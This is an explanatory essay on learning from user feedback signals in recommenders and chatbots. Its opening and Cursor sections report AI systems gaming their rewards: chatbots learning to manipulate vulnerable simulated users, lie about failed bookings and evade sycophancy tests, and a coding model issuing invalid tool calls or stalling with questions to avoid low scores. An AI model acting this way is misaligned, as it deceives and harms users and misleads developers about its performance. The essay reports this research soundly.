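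A chatbot can also pick up on differences between users and treat them differently as a result. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users, because testing it on real ones could have harmed them. Their method had four steps:

1. A language model invents a user and writes their opening message. In one setting, for example, a man whose doctor has found high blood pressure asks whether it is too late to give up smoking.
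2. The chatbot, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, answers.
3. Another language model plays the user and rates the answer from 1 to 10.
4. Training treats the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and the process repeats.

When all the simulated users rewarded answers that pleased them in the short term, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence. It also told customers that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

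The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their bad habits, while the others rated it highly when it gave sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

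Two percent of users can have this effect if the chatbot can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose encouraging a bad habit earns 1 point from a gameable user and loses 1 point from anyone else, while careful advice earns 0 points. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would average −0.96 points, so one that couldn't tell users apart would score best by giving them all careful advice. A chatbot that can tell them apart averages 0.02 points by encouraging only the gameable users. That gain is small, but it isn't offset by lower scores from the other 98 percent, because they still get careful advice.

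The researchers designed the users to mean different things by a high rating. Some meant "this helped me" and others meant "you told me what I wanted to hear". The chatbot in effect learned each group's communication style, so pooling their ratings was not the problem. The chatbot used what it had learned to get high ratings rather than to work out what would help. Knowing what each user means by a thumbs up is therefore useful only if the developer rewards the chatbot for satisfying users rather than for getting a thumbs up.

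Using hired annotators gives some protection against chatbots learning tricks aimed at a particular person. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and started talking customers out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests didn't include the kinds of people it had learned to target.

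The booking tool in the simulation always failed, and in another setting people who took up a harmful habit were always glad at first. Because of these exaggerations, the study can't show how often real chatbots would learn to do this. It does show that, to learn this, a chatbot needs only a small group of users who reward harmful answers and some way to recognise them. Both conditions are plausible outside a laboratory.

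Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated the test in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using a different training method and 11 models of different sizes. They made half of the simulated users gameable and measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than it treated the rest.

| Setting | How the model could recognise gameable users | Correlation between model size and harmful targeting |
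|---|---|---|
| Life coaching | The prompt described their character | −0.84 |
| General advice | They wrote as if seeking approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | They wrote as if their views were fixed | +0.72 |

Larger models targeted gameable users less in the coaching setting but more in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the model's role and whether it had to infer which users were gameable. Larger models may be better at inferring this from how a person writes.

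A chatbot can also raise its ratings harmlessly, for example with a warmer tone, so targeting is not inevitable. In the coaching setting, the larger models earned high ratings with much less harmful advice. But these trends give little idea of how leading commercial chatbots would behave, because they point in opposite directions and the largest model in this study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than those chatbots have.

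### When the scoring rules are at fault

Programmers' reactions are in some ways easier to learn from, because code either stays in a project or it doesn't. Cursor trains its code-completion model, Tab, on whether users accept or reject its suggestions, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. For its coding model, Composer, the company also checks whether the code stays in the project. In an A/B test, Jackson and colleagues found that training on users' responses made Composer's edits 2.28 percent more likely to remain and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

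Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid instructions, so Composer learned to issue invalid ones on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid instructions as failures.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward because Composer would otherwise have edited less and less. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked fewer questions after training on heart reactions.

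Cursor had scored missing evidence too generously, so both of Composer's tricks could raise its score by producing nothing for users to judge. Neither trick depended on users sharing a bias or meaning different things by their reactions. With lighter training, Composer might have picked up the tricks more slowly, but the scoring rules would still have rewarded them.

Some unwanted habits don't come from the reward. When the engineers behind Meta's AI characters noticed too many emojis, they removed emojis from the text the reward model saw, so it could no longer favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who saw only the rising count might have concluded that users liked emojis.

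Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. They treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report. This works well when a coding model avoids writing code, since programmers soon complain, but less well when users enjoy the fault, as those who tested GPT-4o's flattering update apparently did.

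## Can a system learn what each user's action means?

A system that knew how each person used feedback buttons could ignore hearts sent as goodbyes, and disregard a superhider's hides while still taking everyone else's seriously. Facebook's engineers dealt with superhiders by hand, and personalised models of search satisfaction make a similar adjustment for time spent on a page. Several research groups have tried to build systems that learn such habits for any button. All of these systems rely on assumptions that can't be checked against the log, because recorded actions alone aren't enough to separate what people like from how they express it.

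### Comparing users with themselves

The simplest method compares how often a user takes an action on one kind of item with how often they take it overall, which is their base rate:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(y \mid a, x)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose Ann hides 20 percent of all posts and 60 percent of gardening posts, while Ben hides 2 percent and 6 percent. Dividing each person's gardening rate by their overall rate gives both a lift of 3, so the method corrects for Ann's tendency to hide more posts. A superhider who hides 90 percent of posts on every topic has a lift of 1 for each topic, so their hides have no effect, as they should.

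However, base rates also depend on what the platform has shown people. Suppose Ann and Ben each hide half of the posts they dislike and none of the others, so a hide means the same from both. If Ann dislikes 40 percent of her feed and Ben 4 percent of his, their base rates are 20 and 2 percent. They each hide 50 percent of the posts of a kind they both always dislike, which gives a lift of 2.5 for Ann and 25 for Ben. Ben then appears to dislike these posts ten times as much, because the method treats Ann's higher base rate as a habit of hiding when it actually results from a worse feed.

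Lift is also unreliable for people who rarely press. If Ben has hidden one post in 1,000, and it was one of only five about gardening, his lift for gardening is 200, even though he may have hidden it by accident. Even a reliable lift doesn't show whether the user was pleased. If Ann thinks the down arrow is a download button, her favourite videos will have the highest lift.

### Guessing the item from the reaction

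Maghakian and colleagues developed a method that turns this comparison into an estimate of satisfaction. They call it personalised interaction-grounded learning. In interaction-grounded learning, a program has to work out from people's reactions whether it did well, because nobody gives it a score. The personalised version assumes that once we know who the user is and how satisfied they are, the item itself makes no further difference to what they press:

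$$P(y \mid a, r, x) = P(y \mid r, x)$$

If Ann enjoys a recipe and a football clip equally, she must be equally likely to save either. Under this assumption, an action can help to identify the item only by revealing how satisfied the user was. The method uses this in five steps:

1. The recommender shows a user one of several possible items.
2. A model learns to guess which item it was from the user and their action alone.
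3. The method compares the probability the model gives to the item actually shown with the probability that the recommender would have shown it anyway. If the first is more than twice the second, the method concludes that the user was not indifferent.
4. It counts this strong reaction as satisfaction, unless the action is one that the developer has marked as negative.
5. The recommender learns to show items that earn higher scores.

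For example, suppose the recommender picks one of ten videos at random, so each has a 10 percent chance. Ann loves one, hates one and doesn't care about the other eight. She saves only the video she loves, so after a save, the probability that it was the video picked rises from 10 to 100 percent. If she scrolls past only the eight she doesn't care about, scrolling raises the probability of each to 12.5 percent. A superhider is equally likely to hide any of the videos, so a hide leaves all ten at 10 percent. Even a very rare action doesn't count as a strong reaction if it is equally rare for every video.

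The threshold of two comes from assuming that users are indifferent to more than half of what a random selection would show them. The method also assumes that a user never takes the same action at two different levels of satisfaction. If an action means indifference, then

$$P(a \mid y, x) = \frac{P(r{=}0 \mid a, x)\,P(a \mid x)}{P(r{=}0 \mid x)} < 2\,P(a \mid x)$$

because the first factor on top is at most 1 and the bottom is more than one half. An action that more than doubles an item's probability therefore can't mean indifference.

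By Bayes' rule, the ratio in step 3 equals the lift, so the method is a base-rate comparison with a cut-off. The cut-off solves part of the earlier problem. Ann's lift of 2.5 and Ben's of 25 are both above the cut-off of two, so both hides count equally as strong reactions. But if Ann disliked 60 percent of her feed, her lift would fall to 1.7 and the method would count her hides as indifference.

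A good recommender can cause the same problem by showing people mostly things they love. Maghakian and colleagues therefore reweight the log to imitate a random selection. If the recommender was ten times as likely to show one video as another, each showing of the first counts a tenth as much.

The requirement that each action correspond to only one level of satisfaction is harder to meet. People often scroll past posts they enjoy, just as they scroll past posts they don't care about. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement doesn't hold in real data, and give accidental presses as an example.

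### Telling love from hate

The method originally had only two levels of satisfaction, so it treated every strong reaction as a success. On real data, it sometimes optimized for obviously negative actions, because people ignore most of what they see, which makes a dislike about as hard to provoke as a like. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third level, for dissatisfaction, and required one action that dissatisfied users sometimes take and satisfied users never do.

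In a test on simulated users who skipped 80 percent of the items they disliked and pressed "dislike" on the other 20 percent, the method learned to avoid those items without being told what a skip meant. It counts each dislike as −1/α, where α is the share of bad experiences that lead to a dislike. Here α is 0.2, so a dislike counts as −5. Each skip still counts as +1, because it is a strong reaction that nobody has marked as negative. Five showings of a disliked item therefore total −5 + 4 = −1, an average of −0.2. The recommender avoids the item because this average is lower than the 0 for an item users are indifferent to.

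But α is the same for every user, so the method still pools this part of communication style. Suppose Ben presses "dislike" on only 5 percent of the items he hates and skips the rest. With α still at 0.2, one dislike and 19 skips total −5 + 19 = 14, an average of 0.7 per showing, and the recommender would send him more of what he hates. In further simulations, the method still worked when dislikes were rarer, though it needed more data. Those tests changed the dislike rate for all users together, so they don't show what happens when Ann's rate differs from Ben's.

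### How well did it work?

Maghakian and colleagues first tried the two-level version on an artificial task, identifying the type of forest on a plot of land from map data. After each guess, one of 100 simulated users replied with one of 100 words. Half the words meant "right" and half meant "wrong", but the meanings were reversed for half the users. The program received the user's ID and the word, but was never given direct confirmation of whether its guess was right.

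The words would have been useless without the IDs, since each meant opposite things to equal numbers of users. With the IDs, the method cleanly separated the users into two groups and the words into two groups. It could identify which group of words was praise because a random guess is usually wrong.

The second test simulated readers of five American news outlets, using reactions to the outlets' Facebook posts from 2016. It compared the personalised three-level method with two recommenders that used one rule for everyone. One rewarded every emoji reaction except Like. It showed CBS News and CNN readers posts they disliked, because those readers used many of the emojis to express displeasure. The other rewarded comments, which worked for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and The New York Times. The three-level method did well for all five groups.

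This shows how badly a shared rule can fit some groups, but the test favours the personalised method. The researchers estimated readers' satisfaction from overall reactions to each post, then made each simulated reaction depend only on the reader's outlet and satisfaction, which is what the method assumes.

The third test was the comparison with engineers' hand-tuned weights in a real image recommender. In the table, 1 means no difference, and brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

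| Action | Three levels of satisfaction | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1.067 (0.999 to 1.152) | 1.005 (0.926 to 1.091) |
| Likes | 1.029 (0.985 to 1.054) | 0.949 (0.914 to 0.988) |
| Dislikes | 1.072 (0.751 to 1.274) | 1.337 (1.141 to 1.557) |

The two-level version raised dislikes by about a third, which is good evidence that the third level matters. Maghakian and colleagues call the three-level version equivalent to the hand-tuned weights when they report these figures, but say in their discussion that it outperformed them. The intervals support only the first description, because the increase in clicks narrowly misses statistical significance and dislikes could have changed by up to a quarter in either direction.

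Matching the hand-tuned weights is still useful, because the engineers set those weights by trial and error and would have to keep adjusting them. The personalised method also clearly beat a recommender trained only on clicks. In a separate comparison, it led to about 30 percent fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks.

None of these tests shows a system learning one person's communication style over time. Maghakian and colleagues explain that each user gave feedback in only one interaction, so the method had to learn communication styles from features that many interactions shared. In the news simulation, the shared feature was the outlet. Even the 100 user IDs in the forest task were more like 100 groups, since each appeared on many examples. Such a method could learn that CNN readers use emojis differently from Fox readers, but it would not detect a superhider whose recorded features looked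 like everyone else's.

### Fewer errors near the threshold, and longer conversations

A strict cut-off is fragile when data are limited. If an item has a 10 percent chance of appearing, an estimate of 19.9 percent gives it a score of 0 and an estimate of 20.1 percent gives it a 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, replaced the jump with a gradual slope. They also proved the first guarantee for personalised feedback. If the assumptions hold, the learner's average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks as data accumulate, and the guaranteed limit on that shortfall halves with eight times as much data.

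Zhang and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. After a correct guess, the program received a picture of the next digit up, and after a wrong one, a picture of the next digit down. A picture of a 5 therefore meant "right" if the original was a 4 and "wrong" if it was a 6. The program never saw a correct label, but it learned to identify 90.3 percent of new digits, compared with 89.4 percent with the strict cut-off. They call the improvement clear, but results varied by about four points between runs and there were only four runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

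They also tried written feedback. A large language model wrote one good answer to each of 20,000 questions, a much smaller one wrote four bad answers, and a simulated user commented on each. The learner used the comments to get better at picking the good answer. This is encouraging, but a single model wrote all the comments, so the test shows little about how well the method works with people who express themselves differently.

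Other systems don't try to adapt to the writer. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a language model label each follow-up message as positive or negative, using the same instructions for everybody. The paper suggests counting "okay", or moving on, as positive, and leaning towards negative if a message sounds neutral. That would suit someone who praises good answers warmly, but it would underrate the answers given to someone who is always curt.

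Conversations add another difficulty because people often react only to the final result, as Meta's engineers found with clarifying questions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to interactions with several steps. The extended method infers satisfaction from the reaction at the end, then learns which earlier steps tend to lead to a satisfied user.

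In a simulation with three steps, feedback had its usual meaning in 70 percent of episodes and the opposite meaning in the rest. The program could detect which kind of episode it was in, but wasn't told that the kind determined whether the feedback was reversed. Its average reward was about 0.7, close to the best possible 0.729. On restaurant and film bookings, where it had to choose a clarifying question and then a booking, it scored 0.95 out of 1. A language model had written the wrong options, and these may have been easier to spot than a real chatbot's mistakes.

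The developer still has to supply some values by hand. When every possible reply would be equally bad, the user's reaction can't help identify the reply, so the method can't measure how bad the situation is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developer assign a low score, such as 0, to a state in which the chatbot can only say that it doesn't know.

### When silence means something

Most users press nothing most of the time, so a system would learn much more if it could interpret silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* by asking people to train an animated dog. A rat ran in from one edge of the screen every two seconds, and the dog chose a direction. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

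Some people rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Others gave only rewards, so their silence meant "wrong", and a few gave only punishments, so their silence meant "right". The table counts training sessions, grouped by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's right moves and whether they responded to more than half of its wrong ones. The volunteers included many dog trainers. The paid workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and some of them trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

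| Strategy | What silence suggests | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | Little | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly rewards | The move was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly punishes | The move was right | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responds | Little | 3 | 10 |

Over half of the volunteers' sessions relied mostly on rewards, compared with 11 percent of the paid workers'. Dog trainers often learn to reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference. A system that learned to interpret silence from one group would therefore misread many people in the other.

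Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by two numbers. μ₊ is the chance that the trainer stays silent after a move they think was right, and μ₋ is the chance that they stay silent after a move they think was wrong. Someone who mostly rewards might have a μ₊ of 0.1 and a μ₋ of 0.9. If half of the dog's moves are right and this trainer never misjudges one, there is a 90 percent chance that a move followed by silence was wrong. For a trainer with the numbers reversed, there is a 90 percent chance that it was right. The model also allows for trainers' mistakes, which affected about 8.5 percent of the volunteers' responses.

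Their algorithm, I-SABL, learns the task and the trainer's strategy together:

1. It uses rewards and punishments to work out the right move for some of the rat's starting points.
2. It checks how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves from those points.
3. It uses that pattern to interpret silences elsewhere, which improves its estimate of the right moves.
4. It repeats the process until its estimates stop changing.

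An earlier paper by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, reports a study in which 26 people, mostly dog trainers, finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version that ignored silence, and the difference was statistically significant. This is probably the clearest evidence that learning real people's feedback habits can help.

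In another study, the version that ignored silence learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two algorithms that treated rewards and punishments as numbers to add up or average. This supports treating a press as evidence about which move is right, but it doesn't show that adapting to individuals helps.

The dog had several advantages over a recommender. Everyone agreed on what the reward and punishment buttons meant, so the algorithm could use them to interpret silence. There was also one right answer for each rat, and trainers responded often. Suppose instead that a chatbot user gives a thumbs up to 1 percent of good answers and a thumbs down to 2 percent of bad ones. If half of the answers are good, even a system that knows these rates exactly can raise its estimate of the chance that an answer was good only from 50 to 50.25 percent after a silence.

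### Learning what people want instead

Most recent work on personalised chatbots deals with taste rather than communication style. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to condense a few of a user's choices between pairs of answers into a short list of numbers, z, with a measure of uncertainty. The reward model then scores each answer given z and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the user's choice from the difference between two scores. The rule linking scores to choices is the same for everybody, and the method assumes that everyone chooses what they want, whereas Maghakian and colleagues let users differ in both what satisfies them and how they show it.

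Poddar and colleagues tested it on simulated users. In one test, two users agreed about the best and worst pets but ranked the middle two differently. In the others, each user judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often models based on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted the users' choices.

| Test | One score for everyone | A range of scores for everyone | Personal scores |
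|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disagreements only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two kinds of user | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four kinds of user | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The middle column is distributional preference learning, which can detect that people disagree but can't identify who holds which view. The gains from personal scores look large partly because the researchers removed the questions on which all users agreed. There were only two kinds of user, and they disagreed on every remaining question, so no single set of scores could do much better than chance. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary conversations, where people often want the same thing.

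The researchers also reversed some of each user's earlier choices to imitate careless voting. With a quarter of those choices reversed, personal scores still beat the alternatives. With half reversed, the choices carried no information and the method did no better than a pooled model.

A user who consistently misreads the task would be a worse problem than a careless user. As with choices among three answers, the method could correctly predict every later vote by that user and still give them the wrong answers.

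Researchers in 2026 have mostly tried to learn users' tastes faster or more reliably. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the same voting formula but reduces the influence of z when a user's choices give weak evidence about their tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also infers a personal reward from earlier choices.

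A common shortcut is to put a user's earlier choices in the reward model's prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for also training the model briefly on those choices when it encounters the user. *P-GenRM* (2026) has the model write a description of the user and scoring rules suited to the situation, because the same person may want different things in different situations. These methods could help a chatbot learn that Ann wants short answers at work and long ones at home, but they don't by themselves show whether her thumbs up means "good answer" or "goodbye".

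### When one person's style changes

Maghakian and colleagues say the problem is unsolvable if there is no limit on how much a user's style can vary with content. They hope a version with restricted variation will be workable.

Farewells show how much harm this can do. Suppose 5 percent of the answers Ben receives are farewells, and he sends hearts only to farewells, 30 percent of the time. His base rate is 1.5 percent, so farewells have a lift of 20, and the personalised method would rate them very highly for him. In Meta's pooled data, messages containing "bye" were only about twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so personalising the reward would make the error worse for Ben. The developer could prevent this by comparing farewells only with other farewells, but would first have to realise that the end of a conversation affects how people use hearts.

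Habits can also change over time. In one of Loftin's studies, trainers kept to a single strategy in 84.7 percent of sessions. The most common change, in 6.9 percent, was from mostly rewarding to both rewarding and punishing, perhaps because trainers wanted to correct rare mistakes once the dog had learned the task. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes another sensible habit, praising good behaviour less as the learner gets used to it. It also describes trainers praising a mediocre action because it is an improvement, then punishing it later.

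A chatbot's user might likewise stop giving a thumbs up once good answers are normal. A system that assumed a fixed style would infer that the answers had got worse. Re-estimating everybody's style each week would avoid that mistake but could cause the opposite one. If the answers really did get worse and Ann gave fewer thumbs up, the system might infer that she had just lost interest in the button.

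### New users and privacy

A new user has no history, so the system must either treat them as average or guess their habits from people who seem similar. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) studies how quickly a reward model can adapt to new people. In its test on summaries of Reddit posts, it sets aside 50 comparisons from each new user for the model to adapt to. That would be a lot to expect from everyday use. Developers rated about 0.6 percent of their turns with Google's coding assistant, and at that rate a user would need more than 8,000 turns to give 50 ratings.

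Guessing from similar people works for habits that correlate with recorded features, such as age or choice of newspaper, but it could be unfair to anyone who differs from their group. If most older users click freely, the system may discount the clicks of an older user who clicks only on things they love.

Learning about individuals also means keeping records about them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personalised reward models generally rely on lasting user IDs or interaction histories. Its researchers used a language model to turn users' histories into short descriptions of their preferences, interests and style. These descriptions are easier to store than thousands of messages, but they could reveal a lot if they leaked. Poddar's method doesn't need personal details such as age or gender, but it does need a few of the user's own choices, which may also be revealing.

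Recording only how someone uses a button would be less intrusive. In principle, Facebook needed just one label per person to treat superhiders differently, but it had to examine what people hid and liked to decide who should get that label.

### A personal reward can learn to flatter

Even a system that interpreted every press correctly could use that knowledge badly. In interaction-grounded learning, r is whatever hidden state connects items to reactions, and it may not reflect the user's long-term interests. If Ann gives a thumbs up whenever a chatbot praises her business plans, the method will infer that praise satisfies her, which may be true even if the plans are bad.

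A pooled model gives Ann some protection from flattery, because it averages her reactions with those of people who dislike it. A personal model removes that protection. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, chatbots had to learn for themselves which few users would reward harmful encouragement. A personal model would make such users easier to find, since it would already summarize what each one likes to hear.

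Poddar and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could refuse to answer when it remains too uncertain about what a user wants. That might help when a user's choices conflict, but if someone always votes for flattery, the chatbot would have little uncertainty and so little reason to refuse. A more promising safeguard is to personalise only part of the reward. The developer could let Ann's feedback determine an answer's tone and length while applying the same test of accuracy to everybody's answers. This wouldn't cover matters with no agreed right answer, such as whether Ann should leave her husband, where flattery could do the most damage.

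## Does it help to ask users what they meant?

A platform that can't tell why somebody pressed a button can ask them, using a menu of reasons after the press, a satisfaction survey, or an invitation to explain in their own words. The answers add information from outside the log of presses, so they can help separate people's tastes from their communication styles. But answering is also a feedback action, so people may understand the question differently, and some will never answer it.

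### What does a menu of reasons add?

In November 2014, Facebook began showing users a menu after they hid a post. Marra explained in *More Ways to Control What You See in Your News Feed* that users could ask to see less from the person or Page behind the post, and could then unfollow them.

The options Facebook offered people who hid a post separate those who are tired of a friend from those who disliked one post. But the options concerned what Facebook should do next, not why the person had hidden the post. A superhider who had finished reading had no reason to choose either option, and neither did someone who disliked only that post, so Facebook couldn't distinguish them by their choices. Facebook still needed a special rule for superhiders eight months later.

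An option such as "I've already read this" could tell the two apart, but only if superhiders chose it. On the invented platform described earlier, 62.5 percent of hides signalled dislike. Suppose ordinary users give a reason for 20 percent of their 5,400 hides, and superhiders for only 1 percent of their 9,000. The platform then receives 1,080 reasons from ordinary users and 90 from superhiders, about 81 percent of which indicate dislike. A developer who took these reasons as typical would overestimate how often a hide signals dislike. Looking at superhiders separately would solve most of the problem, because 90 honest answers are enough to show that their hides differ from those of ordinary users.

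Chatbot feedback menus usually list kinds of fault. In May 2023, giving ChatGPT a thumbs up or down opened a window with a text box and a few checkboxes. Cooper and Zafiroglu link the checkboxes to a common aim in AI development, that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. A user could therefore tick a box to tell OpenAI whether a thumbs down meant the answer was false or just unhelpful.

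The boxes also limit what people can report. After surveying 526 ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu concluded that the form encouraged quick, frequent comments on how well individual answers performed, and discouraged discussion among users. Suppose a teacher thinks chatbots shouldn't write pupils' homework at all. If she gives an essay a thumbs down and ticks a box, the record will look like a complaint about that essay.

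Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to discuss the purposes of chatbots with the public, instead of only collecting individual preferences. Such discussions could bring out objections like the teacher's, but they wouldn't reveal what Ann meant by one thumb rating. Over three quarters of their respondents were under 35, and some came from AI forums. But their criticism depends less on the sample than on the design of the form, which was the same for everybody.

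### Do people understand the form?

A menu helps only if users and developers understand it the same way. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with AI features, such as chatbots and shopping assistants. Eight had no way to give feedback, which left 32 to review. The researchers also had 24 employees of the online marketplace eBay rate three products each on 11 criteria, including how clear the wording was, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype form.

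Some existing forms offered reasons such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal" without explaining them. The eBay evaluators also found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". If a shopper asks for size 9 boots and the assistant recommends size 7, one person might call the answer irrelevant and another might call it inaccurate. A developer counting the labels would then record the same problem as two different ones.

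In the prototype tests, people mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of online threats such as harassment. Those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues recommend merging the overlapping categories. This would make the form easier to answer but would lose distinctions that a company might need to investigate bias.

People also disagreed about what the thumbs were for. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, some thought they were rating that item and others the whole feature. A shopper who dislikes having AI on the site might give a thumbs down to an accurate description. Some participants assumed the thumbs were only for voting and looked elsewhere when they had something serious to report. If real users do the same, thumbs ratings will miss some of the worst answers.

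Most products gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback, such as whether the company would use it to train the model for everybody or only to adjust that user's recommendations. Users' beliefs about this could change what they mean by a thumbs up or down. Someone who expects only their own results to change might press thumbs down for "not for me", while someone who expects the company to retrain the model might save it for mistakes. In Cen and colleagues' music experiment, people changed their behaviour after learning what an algorithm would count.

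Frik and colleagues suggest adding a label such as "Share feedback on image" and explaining how the company will use the answers. These are easy ways to make users' communication styles more alike, so the developer has fewer differences to work out afterwards.

A thumbs up would often still be hard to interpret. The products almost always invited negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. About half of the participants thought a list of reasons would help after a thumbs up too. The reasons they suggested, such as accurate text and a good tone, wouldn't identify people who clicked it just to say goodbye.

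These tests are good at finding misunderstandings, but with 13 participants aged 36 to 70, they can't show how common each one is. The participants were also imagining faults the researchers had described. They might have read the form less patiently if a real answer had annoyed them.

### Can a survey reveal what a like means?

A survey can reach people who never click anything, and everyone gets the same question. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) describes a survey that Facebook shows at random to people watching Reels, its short videos. Viewers answer the question "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale.

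Because the survey appears at random times, the answers don't come only from videos that people loved or hated enough to press a button. Some selection bias remains, because viewers can still ignore the question. Meta (2026) calls the answers "extremely sparse" and trains a model to predict what other viewers would have said. The model's inputs include Facebook's existing predictions of what viewers will do, so it can learn from the survey how closely each kind of action is related to interest, and engineers don't have to guess.

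According to Meta figures reported by Social Media Today, recommendations matched people's true interests 48.3 percent of the time before the surveys and more than 70 percent afterwards. If Meta defined true interests by survey answers, it got much better at predicting those answers, which isn't quite the same as pleasing people. However, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. Retention is the most reassuring of these because it doesn't depend on how people answer a survey.

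Random surveys are much less useful for learning one person's habits. Suppose Ann watches 100 videos a day, Facebook asks her about one in 1,000, and she answers a third of the time. She will give about 12 answers a year. If she likes one video in 20, on average fewer than one of those answers will be about a video she liked.

A platform could learn more by combining survey answers from people who use the feedback buttons in similar ways. On the invented platform, a few hundred answers from the heaviest hiders would show that they enjoy about half of what they hide, which the platform could not learn from the log alone. It could then ignore their hides, but it would be wrong about any heavy hider who does dislike nearly everything.

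People also use rating scales differently. Ann may give five points to anything pleasant, while Ben saves five for the best video of the month. Subtracting each person's average would correct for this, but it has the same drawback as dividing by base rates.

Users' answers also depend on which question they are asked. Someone asked whether a video matches their interests might give a high mark to a dull video about their hobby and a low mark to an enjoyable one on an unfamiliar subject.

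### Why do people seldom explain themselves?

Written feedback lets people report faults that aren't on any menu, but they don't often give it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a study that found feedback in only about 4 percent of a million ChatGPT conversations, some of it as brief as "wrong". To find out why, they interviewed 16 chatbot users, 11 of them experienced with complex tasks.

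Several users could see that something was wrong but struggled to put it into words. Others found it quicker to fix the text themselves, especially when the chatbot had already misunderstood them more than once. Checking whether the chatbot had acted on a comment also took effort, and chatbots rarely asked what people meant. Most of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback, so written feedback comes disproportionately from people who already know how to use a chatbot.

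Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with tools to help users give feedback. For example, users could comment on a highlighted passage or open a side conversation in which the chatbot asked questions to help them work out what they wanted. Twenty people did one writing task with each interface.

| Users' feedback messages | Ordinary ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
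|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Gave specific changes to make | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The difference in clear wording could easily be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. Some of the extra length may be quoted text, because FeedbackGPT added highlighted passages to people's messages.

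The better feedback took more effort. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and on average people rated their finished work about the same with either interface. The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each task. Somebody who wants a quick recipe probably won't have a side conversation about what was wrong with it. Aids like these could therefore skew written feedback even further towards patient people with long tasks.

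### What do people write without a form?

People also react to an answer in their next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It classed 82 percent as neutral, 17 percent as negative and 1 percent as positive. The researchers read a sample themselves and found that about 86 percent of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

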